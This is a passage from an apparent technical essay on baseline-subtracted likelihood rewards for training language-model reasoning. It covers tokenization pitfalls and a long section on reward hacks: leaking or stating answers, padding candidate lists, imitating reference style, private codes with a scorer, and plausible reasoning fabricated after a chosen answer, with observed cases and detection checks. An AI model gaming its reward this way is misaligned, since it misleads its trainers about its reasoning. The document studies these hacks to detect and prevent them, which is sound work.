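The end of the target can also be ambiguous. A space belongs to the next word's token, so the probability of "␣mat" includes every longer word that begins with that token. For example, GPT-2 splits "matron" into "␣mat" and "ron". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can sum to more than one. If a model is certain to write "␣mat" and then "ron", both "mat" and "matron" get a probability of 1.

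They and Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived the same correction. Let b(c) be the total probability, after the text c, of all tokens that begin a new word, plus the probability that the text ends. For a one-word target, the corrected probability is

$$p(y^* \mid x, z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) \cdot \frac{b(x, z, y^*)}{b(x, z)}$$

The numerator requires the word to end where the target ends, and the denominator requires a new word to start where the target starts. For a target of several words, the factors between words cancel, leaving only those at the target's start and end. The model's usual scoring pass already computes the probabilities needed for b.

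Leaving the end-of-answer token out of the score can change the sign of a gain. Suppose the target is "4", the scorer splits numbers into digits, and the context leads the model to the wrong answer "42". The context can then raise the score of "4", because it is also the first digit of "42". Length normalization divides by 1 in both passes, so it does not change the result.

| | Probability of "4" | Probability that the number then ends | Both |
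|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| With context | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The correction lowers this context's gain from 1.10 nats to −0.69. Including the closing tag in the target has a similar effect, because the scorer then has to predict that the answer is finished.

It is hard to say how often this matters for rewards, since both papers tested the correction on how well word probabilities predict human reading times. Pimentel and Meister found that it improved predictions slightly but consistently on four datasets, while Oh and Schuler found that it worsened them on two. Oh and Schuler expect the largest effects next to spaces to which the model assigns a low probability, for example where a comma is more likely. An answer that ends where the scorer assigns a low probability to stopping would be a similar case.

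A target with no text before it needs a different correction because, as Pimentel and Meister note, many tokenizers omit the leading space from the first word of a text. "Canberra" on its own and "Canberra" after a question may therefore be different tokens, which is another reason to keep the question in the baseline pass.

### One tokenization or all of them

The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it:

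$$p(y^* \mid x, z) = \sum_{s \in T(y^*)} \pi(s \mid x, z)$$

Here T(y\*) is the set of possible tokenizations of the target. Likelihood rewards normally use only the canonical one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the resulting string probabilities can sum to less than one, because the model also gives some probability to every other tokenization. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the full sum over T(y\*) is #P-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely.

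The canonical tokenization usually has nearly all the probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, used sampling to estimate a text's total probability across all tokenizations. Leaving out the non-canonical ones changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 percent in most cases, though the difference was larger for texts with long, complex words.

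An error of 0.5 percent in the log-likelihood could be large next to a small gain on a long target, but it changes the gain only if the canonical tokenization's share of the probability differs between the passes with and without the context. For a 2,000-token chapter with a perplexity of 20, the log-likelihood is about −5,990 nats, so 0.5 percent is 30 nats, not far below the gain that earns VR-CLI's highest reward. If the share is 98 percent without the context and 99 percent with it, the error in the gain is 0.01 nats.

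The share can differ enormously when one pass has a bad boundary. In the GPT-2 example, the separate space token excludes "␣one", the tokenization with almost all the probability. Putting the boundary in the right place is much easier than summing over the alternative tokenizations.

An unusual split inside the context is probably less serious. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on a single tokenization still perform well despite major changes to how their input is split. However, a model may handle an oddly split context well and still give an oddly split target a low probability.

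### Scorers with different tokenizers

Dividing the gain by the number of target tokens can mislead when a researcher compares scorers or applies one reward threshold to several. Suppose one scorer treats "2146" as a single token and another splits it into four digits. For both, the context raises the probability of the whole number from 0.001 to 0.40. The second scorer gives each digit a probability of about 0.18 without the context and 0.80 with it, so its per-token gain is a quarter of the first scorer's.

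| Measure of the improvement | One token | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain (nats) | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Gain per token | 5.99 | 1.50 |
| Gain per character or byte | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Increase in mean token probability | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The two scorers assign the same probability to the answer, but the gain per token is four times as large for the first, while RLPR's difference of mean probabilities is larger for the second. The total gain and the gain per byte do not depend on the number of tokens. The mean token probability cannot be converted in a similar way, because it depends on how the total log-probability is distributed among the tokens.

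In UTF-8, the standard encoding, each character of plain English text takes one byte, but a common Chinese character takes three, and the two characters of "√2" take four. Either unit works for comparing scorers on the same target. Across languages or notations, the choice of unit changes which targets appear to have the larger gain. Measuring per byte does not remove every effect of tokenization. Vieira and colleagues report that a model's measured loss per byte improves significantly when they estimate the probability of the character string instead of its canonical tokens.

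### Equivalent answers

"4", "four" and `$4$` (the digit in mathematical notation) can all be correct answers to the same question, and they compete for probability, as in Holtzman and colleagues' examples of surface form competition. Let S be the set of correct wordings, including the reference y\*. The gain then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(S \mid x, z)}{\pi(S \mid x)}}_{\text{correct answer}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid S, x, z)}{\pi(y^* \mid S, x)}}_{\text{choice of wording}}$$

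In the example below, one context contains useful reasoning and the other two only establish a notation. The reference is "4".

| Context | "4" | "four" | `$4$` | Gain, reference only | Gain, most probable wording | Gain, sum of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Useful reasoning | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Establishes plain digits | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
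| Establishes dollar signs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.76 | −2.71 | 0.93 | 0 |

If the reward counts only the reference answer as written, context that signals the answer will be in plain digits adds five times as much reward as the reasoning does, even though it doesn't make a correct answer more likely. Subtracting the no-context baseline or a group mean doesn't correct this, because the notation can vary between rollouts. Specifying the notation in the prompt helps, because the context then has less influence on it.

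Using only the most probable wording removes the penalty for dollar signs but still rewards contexts that favor any one notation. Only the sum over wordings ranks the reasoning first. This sum is also the probability that a checker accepting exactly the wordings in S would accept an answer sampled from the policy. VeriFree's reward is the same quantity for a single string. Each wording must include a closing delimiter, or the probability of "4" would also count "4.0".

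MIG can use several equivalent reference answers. To test this option, Wang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write short answers for 7,500 MATH training problems, with up to five forms per problem. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 61.4 percent. Their breakdown by difficulty fits a test of 500 problems, so the difference is only four or five answers. The gain could easily be chance, since they did only one training run per setting.

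Zhou and colleagues also tried using several reference answers per question. They sampled answers from a trained 8-billion-parameter model, kept those that a rule-based checker accepted, and used the enlarged set to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with VeriFree. Results on four mathematics tests improved slightly. Mathematical answers are short and have relatively few common forms, so neither experiment shows how much alternative wordings would help with explanations or essays, which have too many possible wordings to list.

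### Checking a gain for these effects

A researcher can check for most of these problems before training:

1. Tokenize the target once, including its closing delimiter, and use the same token ids in both passes.
2. Have the software end both inputs with the same delimiter. Then tokenize each complete text in one go and confirm that the target's tokens are unchanged. If they are not, move the boundary, as VeriFree does.
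3. Record the gain on the first target token separately. If it is large and nearly the same for every context, including filler, the boundary or the format is the likely cause. Later tokens need checking too, because in the earlier two-token example the filler gained more on the second token than on the first.
4. Score the same contexts again with several paraphrases of the target. If their ranking changes, the reward depends partly on wording. For short answers, use the summed probability of the equivalent forms instead.

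## Hacks that survive the subtraction

Subtracting the no-context baseline removes what the two scoring passes share, such as the difficulty of the question and the familiarity of the answer. The generated context is present in only one pass, so its whole effect stays in the reward. A policy can therefore raise the reward with any text that makes the target more likely. That text may be sound reasoning, but it may also be an unsupported answer, a list of candidate answers, an imitation of the reference's style, or a phrase that happens to raise the target's likelihood under one scorer.

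### Stating the answer

Suppose a target has a probability of 0.1 without context. Reasoning in the context raises it to 0.3, and a statement of the answer then raises it to 0.97. The reasoning adds 1.10 nats and the statement adds 1.17, but the statement alone would have added the full 2.27. The gain from a context that includes the answer therefore hardly depends on the rest of the context.

This is a hack if the policy has access to the reference answer when it writes, because a correct statement then leaks that answer. Without that access, a correct statement is just a correct guess.

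When the target is hidden, a log-probability reward penalizes wrong guesses heavily. Suppose a wrong statement lowers the reference's probability from 0.1 to 0.005, a loss of 3.00 nats. The policy must then be right more than 57 percent of the time for stating an answer to score better than writing nothing, and more than 78 percent of the time for it to score better than reasoning that reliably raises the probability to 0.3. Using plain probability as the reward lowers the second threshold to 31 percent. Adding a floor at zero, as in RLPR, lowers it to 23 percent, because a wrong guess then scores no worse than an empty context.

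A simple check is to cut off the context just before it first states the target, then score the target. In the example, the bare statement's gain drops to zero and the reasoning keeps its 1.10 nats. But searching for "2146" to find the cutoff would miss "two less than 2148". Genuine arithmetic also states the answer in its last line, so the scorer would have to do that last step itself.

### When the policy can see the target

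Some methods show the policy the target on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) trains a teacher model to explain known solutions to a student model. The reward is the student's average log-probability over the solution tokens plus a weighted minimum, so a single step to which the student still assigns low probability lowers the score. The paper notes that a teacher could exploit this by repeating the solution, so it adds a second term that favours explanations whose steps would make sense to the student given only the question.

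The multiplication 37 × 58 shows why a term of this kind works. The student gives "2146" a probability of 0.001, so an explanation can gain at most 6.91 nats. But the student would have written the sentence "The answer is 2146" with roughly the same probability, so that sentence carries about 6.91 nats of surprise. If the trainer subtracts the surprise from the gain, a bare answer earns about nothing. A good explanation reaches the same number through steps that are each fairly predictable. However, even ordinary word choices add up to a lot of surprise over several hundred tokens, so a plain sum would penalise long explanations. An average would penalise leaks too little, because one leaked number barely changes it.

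Other researchers try to detect the leak directly. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them. The rewriting model is penalized if its rewrite lowers the reference answer's perplexity by more than a set fraction. VR-CLI rewards its policy for the same kind of drop. Useful help and a leak can both lower perplexity, so a drop alone does not show which occurred.

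A judge that reads the text can sometimes distinguish teaching from giving away the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor by reinforcement learning and has a simulated student attempt each problem before and after the conversation. A separate language model reads the conversation and rejects it if the tutor gave away the answer or solved key steps without involving the student.

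*Dr. Free* (2026) uses stronger baselines instead. It trains a model to write questions for search agents, and rewards each question by how much the evidence raises the likelihood of the answer. The baselines include "shortcut contexts", such as the source alone or a single passage. In its examples, adding one of these shortcuts to the baselines turns a positive gain negative, because the shortcut already supported the answer. The method also rejects any question that contains its own answer.

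*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) shows that leakage can grow during training. It trains agents with access to information that they will not have later, and counts outputs that contain words such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information". The share of such outputs rose during training for every kind of information tested. A penalty of 0.1 per occurrence reduced it only slightly. The true extent of the leakage could be larger, because the count includes only outputs that mention the hint explicitly.

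### Naming a few words in BOW

In *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the policy reads part of a mystery story and reasons about what the next word could be, without seeing it. A frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model then reads only that reasoning and predicts the word. The reward is the probability it gives to the real next word, or zero if that word is not among its 100 most likely tokens. BOW does not subtract a no-context score, and the subtraction would cancel anyway because BOW trains with GRPO.

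Shen and colleagues wanted the reasoning to describe the kind of word that could follow. They were concerned that the policy would instead learn to name a few specific words, which they call "collapsing", and added a penalty to prevent it:

$$R(z) = J(w^* \mid z) - \alpha \sum_{w} \left| J(w \mid z) - J(w \mid x) \right|$$

J is the frozen scorer, w\* is the real next word, x is the story so far, and α is 0.1. The sum covers the 100 tokens that the scorer rates most likely given the story without the reasoning. The penalty grows as the reasoning moves the scorer's predictions away from the ones it makes without it. This discourages reasoning that names one word, but it also discourages reasoning that corrects a wrong initial prediction.

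Shen and colleagues had converted six tests into choices between possible next words. An ablation used these tests to compare models trained with and without the penalty.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen, penalty | Qwen, no penalty | Llama, penalty | Llama, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 88.40 | 85.84 | 87.91 | 84.74 |
| PIQA | 89.06 | 85.05 | 89.27 | 84.65 |
| StrategyQA | 64.21 | 54.81 | 62.17 | 50.51 |
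| TruthfulQA | 65.86 | 71.43 | 67.53 | 74.21 |
| ARC, harder part | 80.02 | 80.63 | 79.11 | 76.89 |
| WinoGrande | 66.81 | 72.14 | 64.71 | 68.59 |
| Average | 75.73 | 74.98 | 75.12 | 73.27 |

Shen and colleagues take the higher averages as evidence that the penalty helps, but the whole advantage comes from StrategyQA. If that test is excluded, the models trained without the penalty have the higher average, by 1.0 point for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

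A human study found a similar trade-off. Annotators compared the reasoning of four Qwen-based models on 150 contexts and chose the best, with ties allowed. For depth of reasoning, they chose the penalised model 83 percent of the time and the unpenalised one 52 percent. For naming or describing the word they expected, they chose the penalised model 41 percent of the time and the unpenalised one 81 percent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can make the descriptions too general.

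Naming words may not have been a reward hack here. The policy could not see the target, so each named word was a guess, and the annotators mostly agreed with the guesses. In the example that Shen and colleagues print, the untrained model also named specific words. But the reward does encourage the habit, because it is a probability rather than a log-probability.

### Listing several candidates

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring predictions under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The logarithm has this property. If the policy believes that candidate k is correct with probability $p_k$, and its text leads the scorer to assign probability $q_k$, the expected log-likelihood is

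$$\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -H(p) - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the text, and the divergence is zero only if q equals p, so the expected log-probability is highest when q equals p. Subtracting the no-context score does not change this maximum, because that score does not depend on the text either. The expected probability, $\sum_k p_k q_k$, is instead highest when the scorer puts all its probability on the most likely candidate, however uncertain the policy is.

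In the next example, the policy's probabilities that three candidates are correct are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scorer gives each candidate a probability of 0.02 without context.

| Context | Scorer's probabilities | Expected gain (nats) | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the likeliest candidate | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| Lists all three with their odds | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
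| Lists all three as equals | 0.33 each | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| Lists ten, including seven it does not believe | 0.10 each | 1.61 | 0.10 |

The log-based gain rewards an honest list more than a confident guess, while the probability favors the guess, as in BOW. Shen and colleagues did not try a log reward, which might have weakened the incentive to guess without the extra penalty. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models showed the same difference, spreading their answers more widely when trained on log-probabilities.

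A list expresses honest uncertainty if its candidates and their weights match the policy's own probabilities. Adding candidates to which the policy gives almost no probability is padding. The padded list in the table scores 1.20 nats lower than the equal list of three, so group-relative training would discourage padding. But the padded list still has a positive gain, so a positive gain does not rule out padding.

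All this assumes that the scorer gives each listed option substantial probability, which it may not. Shen and colleagues gave two models a piece of reasoning about a dehydrated runner who grabs a bottle at an aid station. The reasoning lists water, a sports drink, juice and an electrolyte solution as possibilities. The Llama scorer gave "water" a probability of 0.76, "sports" 0.02 and "juice" 0.002. A Qwen model gave "water" more than 0.999. If the story had continued with "juice", the list would have received very little reward from either model.

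Padding earns a much larger reward if the scorer can pick out the right candidate. A policy that can only estimate 37 × 58 might list every whole number from 2140 to 2149. A scorer that can work out the last digit, 6, could then raise the probability of "2146" from 0.001 to 0.6, for a gain of 6.40 nats. That is more than the 5.99 nats for written working, even though the policy never did the multiplication and left the scorer to identify the answer.

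To detect a policy that lists candidate answers instead of calculating one, a researcher can also score some wrong candidates. A list makes these more likely than they were without context, while a real calculation makes them less likely. The researcher can also ask the policy for a single final answer, which will often be wrong if the policy relies on lists.

### Imitating the reference

A context can also make the target more likely by matching its vocabulary, notation or tone. These small effects add up over a long target. Matching style may be easier to learn than reasoning, because the references in a dataset often share a style. If every answer in a legal dataset opens with the same phrase, each prompt pushes the policy toward that phrase. The reasoning differs from question to question, so the policy gets far fewer chances to learn any particular piece of it.

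Under group-relative training, the incentive weakens over time, because the right style lifts a rollout above the group's average only while some of the others lack it. The average gain stays higher after they all adopt it, however, and a researcher could mistake the increase for better reasoning.

Keeping the context and swapping the target shows how much of the gain is specific to the story. If a plan raises the log-likelihood of its own chapter by 40 nats and that of a chapter from another book by 30, only about 10 of the 40 nats are specific to the story. The follow-up to VR-CLI includes such a comparison in its reward as a precaution, but this is not evidence that the original policy had been imitating style.

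Swapping targets within one dataset gives the cleanest result, because the references then share a style but not their content. The two questions should have different answers, which rules out many pairs of yes-or-no questions. Testing on new questions would not expose the problem, because a shared style helps there too.

### Text that works on one scorer

A policy trained against one scorer for thousands of steps may exploit that scorer's quirks, finding text that raises the target's probability only for that model. If the same network is both policy and scorer, training could produce a private code in which an odd phrase stands for an answer.

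Clear evidence shows that policies exploit particular checkers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters to mark mathematical answers during reinforcement learning. This checker had done well on a fixed set of answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o mark the policy's new answers. The checker's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, test accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. Training remained stable with a rule-based checker and with the same small model without fine-tuning.

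That result does not transfer directly to likelihood rewards. A checker accepts or rejects an answer that the policy wrote, so a single trick may work on every question. A likelihood scorer measures the probability of a particular reference, and a phrase that raises the probability of "2146" on one question will not usually raise that of "Canberra" on the next. A trick that works across many questions would have to rely on something the references share, such as their style.

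The obvious test is to score the reasoning with a second model. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write reasoning for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It then measured how well Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2 could predict the answers from that reasoning. Averaged over three runs, their scores rose with Llama's during training. The paper argues that GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, should not be able to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

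This is good evidence against a private code, but it does not rule out contexts that state the answer. GPT-2 can copy "the answer is 18" as easily as Llama can. Running the second scorer on contexts cut off before the answer would be more informative. Each scorer also needs its own no-context pass, since a weak model usually gains more from context.

Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement. If the second model gains little, the text may depend on a quirk of the first model, or the second model may be unable to use the argument. Two models trained on similar data can also share a bias.

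### Reasoning written for a chosen answer

A policy may choose an answer first and then write an argument that leads to it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls the harmful version *implicit reward hacking*, in which a plausible but fabricated chain of reasoning hides the exploit that produced the answer. A reader cannot see the exploit because the text looks like a normal solution.

The no-context baseline gives some protection here if the policy is also the scorer. A policy that can already produce the answer from memory will usually give it a high probability directly after the question, so adding the argument can raise that probability only slightly. This protection disappears if the scorer is a weaker model or if the policy can see the target. For example, a policy that has memorised that 2,027 is prime can write out a convincing search for divisors. If the weaker scorer has not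 memorised this, the search gets credit for the full increase in the answer's probability.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a related problem on difficult science questions, where models reached correct answers by guessing and then checking the guess. The paper conjectures, but does not claim to show, that training on final answers encourages this, since such a reward gives the same credit whether the model derived the answer or guessed and checked it. The baseline-subtracted gain also fails to distinguish the two if the reasoning presents the guess convincingly.

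A researcher can look for such cases by changing an intermediate step. If replacing a partial result with a wrong number leaves the target just as likely, the scorer was not relying on that step. A large effect shows that the scorer used the step, but not how the policy found the answer, because the policy may have invented the argument after finding it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* looks instead at how much reasoning effort a model needs. One version of that idea is to make the policy answer after a quarter or half of its reasoning. If the answer is already right, the rest of the reasoning probably served only to present it.

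### Controls from research on explanations

Researchers who evaluate written explanations faced the problem of stated answers several years earlier. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures how much an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's output. Like the no-context baseline, the method subtracts the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, but it also controls for leakage. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The LAS score averages the improvement separately over leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two averages.

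Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 5 points, while the other 100 lower it by 15. The plain average is an improvement of 3 points, but the LAS score is −5. The control prevents the gains in the larger, leaking group from hiding the losses in the smaller one, but it also gives 100 examples half the weight.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leak about 85 percent of the time on one dataset and 97 percent on another, and crowd workers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked. Hase and colleagues also checked 600 examples themselves and judged that 428 leaked, 87 of which the detector had missed.

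They also built the control into a training reward:

$$r = \alpha\, p(\hat{y} \mid x, z) - (1 - \alpha)\, p(\hat{y} \mid z)$$

Here ŷ is the output to predict, and p is the simulator's probability. The second term subtracts what the explanation reveals about ŷ without the question. Unlike a no-context baseline, this term differs between rollouts, so subtracting the group mean doesn't cancel it.

With α = 0.5, an explanation that states the answer earns nothing, because the answer's probability is about 0.97 with or without the question. A hint that raises the probability to 0.54 with the question but only 0.10 without it earns 0.22. The same rule would penalise a complete solution that restates the problem or a retrieved page that contains the needed fact.

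The training results were modest. Only one of four experiments that passed gradients through the explanation produced a statistically significant change in LAS, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08. Leakage fell from 86 to 75 percent in one case. Hase and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to the methods considered here, but found it unstable and advise caution about those results.

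*REV* (2022) changes the baseline instead. It compares an explanation with a *vacuous rationale*, a sentence that only combines the question and the answer, so that only new information should count. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that such a sentence already reveals the answer, which leaves almost nothing for any explanation to add. A likelihood reward with this baseline would have the same problem, since the largest possible gain would be close to zero.

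RORA is designed to make the scorer ignore leaked answers. A small, simple model first learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and the words it relies on most become suspected leaks. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. The final scorer then trains on all versions, with a penalty for relying on features that work in only some of them. Jiang and colleagues argue that masking the leaked words does not work for free text.

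They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, using explanations they had deliberately altered. One comparison score omits all three steps, so it is an ordinary baseline-subtracted gain computed with fine-tuned scorers.

| Explanation | Plain gain | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts chosen by people | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus a statement of the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
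| A statement of the answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |
| The question and answer combined in one sentence | 0.505 | 0.043 |

By plain gain, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts, and adding the facts to the answer doesn't change the score. Going from 50% to certainty on a two-way question gains 0.693 nats, so a score of 0.673 is close to the maximum. Under RORA, the two explanations that contain facts score much higher than the two that don't.

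The plain gain did better on unaltered explanations. When four language models wrote the explanations, it ranked the models in the same order as RORA and human judges did. The flaw matters most when something pushes the text toward exploiting it, as training on the gain would.

RORA would be hard to use as a training reward. It trains its scorer on a fixed collection of explanations, but a policy's writing changes with every update, so the scorer would need regular retraining. The rewriting step also needs a set of alternative answers, which an essay or proof does not have. RORA seems more practical for auditing a few checkpoints.

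Neither control detects an argument written for a chosen answer. Hase and colleagues compared models that explain before they know the output with models that write an explanation to support a given output. On CommonsenseQA, the better of the models given the output had a LAS score of 10.32, while its counterpart that explained first scored 3.76. Explanations written toward a known answer were more useful, and they scored higher even though LAS controls for leakage.

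### Observed and hypothetical cases

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* still provides the clearest case of a policy gaming a likelihood reward in training. The model received a bonus for likely responses only when they had already passed a checker. Its responses still became more repetitive, with the share of distinct token pairs falling from 71 percent before training to 18 percent after. A fixed reference rules out this exploit.

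*Privileged Information Distillation* also observes growing leakage, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* observes an exploited checker, but neither case involves the gain on a fixed target. The examples in *Dr. Free* concern an information-gain reward. They show that the reward would have credited poor questions, but not that the model had learned to produce them on purpose.

Several other dangers remain hypothetical. The teacher could have repeated the solution, but its designers ruled this out in advance. *RLP* lags its baseline to guard against degenerate strategies, but does not demonstrate any. *InfoPO* warns that an agent could ask vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?", because long replies change its next action greatly without supplying the missing facts. To test for this, it compares vague and targeted questions whose replies have similar lengths. *IG-Search* (2026) scores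 real search results against randomly chosen ones, a form of placebo context, to avoid giving credit for merely having some retrieved text.

The small number of observed cases is weak evidence that such hacks are rare. A rising gain looks the same whether the policy reasons better or states its guesses sooner, and few of these projects ran the checks that would distinguish the two.

### Does a hidden target and a fixed scorer suffice?

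A defender of baseline-subtracted rewards can reply that a sensible design prevents most of these hacks. The policy cannot copy a target it cannot see, and if the scorer is frozen, the policy cannot lower the baseline or develop a private code with the scorer.

The strongest support for this reply is the earlier result that, for a hidden target, the expected gain equals the reduction in cross-entropy. Text that pushes the scorer toward an arbitrary answer will usually favor a wrong one and lose reward. A context must help predict the reference to gain reward on average, so on this argument a policy cannot exploit the scorer for long without knowing something about the answers.

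The argument is sound, but it depends on the logarithm. If the reward uses a plain probability or is floored at zero, a policy can raise its reward with confident guesses that lower the average log-likelihood. BOW used a hidden target and a frozen scorer, but it still needed a penalty to stop the policy from naming a few words.

A target also does not stay hidden if training repeats the same questions, because the policy can memorise answers that a frozen scorer does not know. Comparing the gain on training questions with the gain on new ones would reveal this. A search agent might instead find the benchmark's answer key online.

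Freezing the scorer prevents some hacks by stopping it from adapting to the policy, but also stops it from correcting a weakness that the policy has found. As the policy's knowledge outgrows the scorer's, the policy can get more reward by stating answers or by arguing for ones it has already chosen. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Here, the reference answer is independent evidence about the result, but the reward includes no such evidence about the reasoning.

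The defence works well against copying and against text that merely confuses the scorer. It does little to stop a policy from imitating the references' style, because knowing how the references sound really does help predict them. It does nothing about correct guesses, since a policy that guesses well has improved the scorer's prediction. Whether guessing correctly counts as a hack depends on whether the designer wanted better predictions or better reasoning.
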